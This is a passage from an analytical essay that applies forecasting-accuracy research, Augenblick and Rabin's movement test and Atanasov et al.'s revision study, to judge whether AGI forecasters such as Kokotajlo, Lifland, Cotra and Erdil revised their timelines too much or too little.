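All three estimates became less certain because they rose toward 50%. Their total movement was 0.06. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their pooled test only when total movement is at least 3, fifty times as much.

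In simulations of forecasters who gave new evidence slightly too little weight, the test detected the error 13% of the time with 10 series of forecasts, 25% with 30 and 63% with 100. A consistent forecaster fails the test about 5% of the time, so a test on 10 series would hardly separate the two groups.

The series must also be independent. Cotra, Lifland and Kokotajlo read the same METR charts and one another's posts, so adding more people's forecasts of AGI by 2036 mostly repeats the same series. Adding forecasts of other events works better. Cotra gave odds of 80% or 20% on ten tasks for 2026, so each starts with an uncertainty of 0.16, for a total of 1.6. Two such lists would have an expected movement of 3.2 once every task was settled, just above the threshold of 3, though her tasks are not fully independent because several depend on the same few models.

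A pooled test would still miss errors in the starting probability. In the simulations, forecasters who started from the wrong probability and then updated perfectly failed no more often than consistent ones. Cotra's 2020 report had a similar problem because its starting estimate was too late.

With enough data, the method can detect bias. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than consistent forecasters would show. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second, so the excess was partly a personal habit. On a betting exchange for sports matches, price movement differed from the consistent amount by only about 1% after the researchers removed very small trades.

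### Small, frequent revisions

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) also shows which habits of revising went with accuracy in the same forecasting tournament. The study covered 515 people who answered questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015, and scored their accuracy from 0 (perfect) to 2.

| How people revised | Error score |
|---|---|
| Small, frequent changes | 0.292 |
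| Large, frequent changes | 0.374 |
| Small, infrequent changes | 0.394 |
| Large, infrequent changes | 0.432 |

Making small revisions and revising often helped for different reasons. People who made small revisions were accurate from the start, so they had little to correct. Those who revised often started out no more accurate than others but improved while the question was open, and they also read more news.

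When Atanasov and colleagues made every recorded change 30% smaller, accuracy got worse by up to 4%. Making changes 20–30% larger improved it by 0.3%, so people were reacting slightly too little and forecasters should not shrink their revisions. This can be consistent with the 20% excess movement in Augenblick and Rabin's results, because someone can swing back and forth too much and still finish too far from the right answer.

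Cotra revised her estimate by 20 points in 2022, the same as the average change in the tournament. The superforecasters, its top performers, averaged 11. Large changes tended to follow poor first forecasts, so the size of her revision is better evidence about her 2020 estimate than about how well she revised it. Crox's later check of her inputs supports this reading.

In the tournament, the median question stayed open for 81 days and people answered an average of 113 questions, so they learned from their scores. AGI forecasters get no such practice, because AGI arrives only once. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that their results may not hold where a few events carry most of the information, as in drug trials. For AGI, a METR assessment or a new kind of model may be such an event.

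It is also unclear how often someone would have to revise an AGI date for the revisions to count as "frequent." Superforecasters changed their estimates about four times per question, or once every three weeks. Four revisions over the life of a question would mean one every two or three years for an AGI date ten years away, which is roughly Cotra's pace. The AI Futures Project's quarterly updates fall between those two rates.

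The finding about news probably applies to AGI timelines too, because frequent checking takes little effort and fresh information helps on any question. The finding about size applies only as a warning sign, since someone who has to move an estimate by decades probably started with a bad one.

### Whether the 2025 lengthening was an overreaction

Between April 2025 and January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years later, and Lifland's three and a half.

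This revision was arguably fair, first because their model contained errors regardless of what AI did next. The evidence about AI was also ambiguous, as Todd found with the faster trend of 2024. After GPT-5 was released without a jump in time horizons, a forecaster could reasonably have given the older trend more weight.

GPT-5 was weak evidence for revising timelines, because horizons were growing at about the pace the group's model had assumed. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. A few quiet months are a weak signal, so people are likely to overreact to them.

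The timing also supports this reading. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that agentic coding had progressed faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. The last two times Kokotajlo moved his estimate to a later date, in November and January, were in or close to that period.

By April, Kokotajlo had reversed about 60% of his lengthening and Lifland about 40%. If they had lengthened their timelines only in response to a lull, their medians should have returned to their earlier values when it ended. The part that remained fits a correction of errors.

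The most doubtful step is the year and a half Kokotajlo added in August 2025 after GPT-5, since he took the same amount off the following April. A reversal does not prove a mistake, because a consistent forecaster sometimes has to reverse an earlier revision. When a probability goes from 50% to 35% and back, its squared changes add up to 0.045 with no gain in certainty, and it would take about 30 such round trips before Augenblick and Rabin's test gave grounds for suspicion. The lengthening was mostly sound, with perhaps a year of overreaction.

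The last shortening has the opposite problem, because the signal was strong but uncertain. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues felt "somewhat more confident" in their forecasts after adding new methods. Less than three months later, METR's assessment implied that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance.

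In the November update, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulation runs that matched METR's estimate. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2x speedup in May, the median moved later. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Discarding the runs that disagree with a measurement is a proper way to update if the measurement is exact, but METR's was not, since it allowed a wide range of plausible speedups. If the 4% prior is taken at face value, the evidence must be 24 times as likely with a real 1.7-fold speedup as without one to make that speedup 50% likely. METR's assessment alone is probably not that strong. Such an unexpected result could also mean the model was wrong, and the group looked for an error without reaching a strong conclusion. The revision went in the right direction on good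 evidence, but it treated that evidence as more certain than it was.

### Whether the steady shorteners updated too little

Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and 2025, and Cotra and Erdil have never moved theirs later. AI progress may have repeatedly surprised them, or they may have made the same mistake each time by revising their estimates less than the evidence warranted.

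A forecaster can revise in the same direction year after year while following the evidence correctly. Suppose AGI will come either early or late, and each year's news independently has a 70% chance of pointing to the correct answer. The probability that five years of news all point the same way is then 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵, or 17%, compared with 6% if the news were equally likely to point either way. So about one in six perfectly consistent forecasters would show a run like Lifland's.

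Repeated revisions in the same direction are also natural when a forecast has a long late tail. The most likely year is then earlier than the median, and if AGI is coming in that year, new evidence will keep moving the median toward it. The forecaster should expect many small revisions toward earlier dates and, less often, a large one toward a later date.

Other evidence supports the charge of updating too little. Erdil's case for a late date assumed that AI revenue growth would slow and stay slow, but it has since sped up. He has moved his median five years earlier since April 2025. About two of those years could come from his raised estimate of the chance of an early explosion in AI progress, which would leave about three as his response to the faster revenue growth. That is a modest response, though the slowdown may still come.

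The charge of moving too little fits Cotra's record less well. Her near-term forecasts have missed in both directions, whereas someone who always moved too little would have missed in only one. Her long-range dates kept moving earlier because most of the mistakes in her 2020 model had made them too late, and she found those mistakes one by one. The mistakes are a reason to distrust her first estimate, but she was right to revise it as she found them.

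It is harder to show that Lifland followed the evidence than that the other two did, because he no longer remembers all his reasons. Without a record of them, a reader can't tell whether he was responding to new evidence or recognizing old evidence late.

### Dates that stay put and dates that nobody can check

Kurzweil has kept 2029 and never published a probability, so nothing shows that he responded to evidence. Even if he turns out to be right, that would be little evidence of how well he revised. Legg has a better case for not changing his estimate, because progress since 2023 could justify keeping it at 50% as the time left shrank. In the tournament, people who often re-entered an unchanged forecast were slightly less accurate than others, with an error score of 0.37 against 0.35, but that difference should count very little against Legg.

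A rolling range changes a forecast only slightly over short periods. If Hassabis's "five to ten years" meant a median wait of seven and a half years and a constant yearly chance, his probability of AGI by the end of 2035 would have fallen from 63% in March 2025 to 60% in January 2026. But readers can't tell from the repeated phrase whether he learned a great deal or very little in those ten months. Hinton's unchanged ten years have the same problem.

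Changing the definition of AGI isn't a fault if the forecaster says so and gives a date under each definition. Cotra said a lower bar was the main reason for her 2022 revision, so readers could discount the revision. Altman has left listeners to work out which definition he meant, so readers can't tell whether his statements followed the evidence or ignored it.

Because Yudkowsky refused to name a year, the tests in this section can't show whether he lagged behind the evidence or was ahead of it, except on the few nearer questions where he gave a number.
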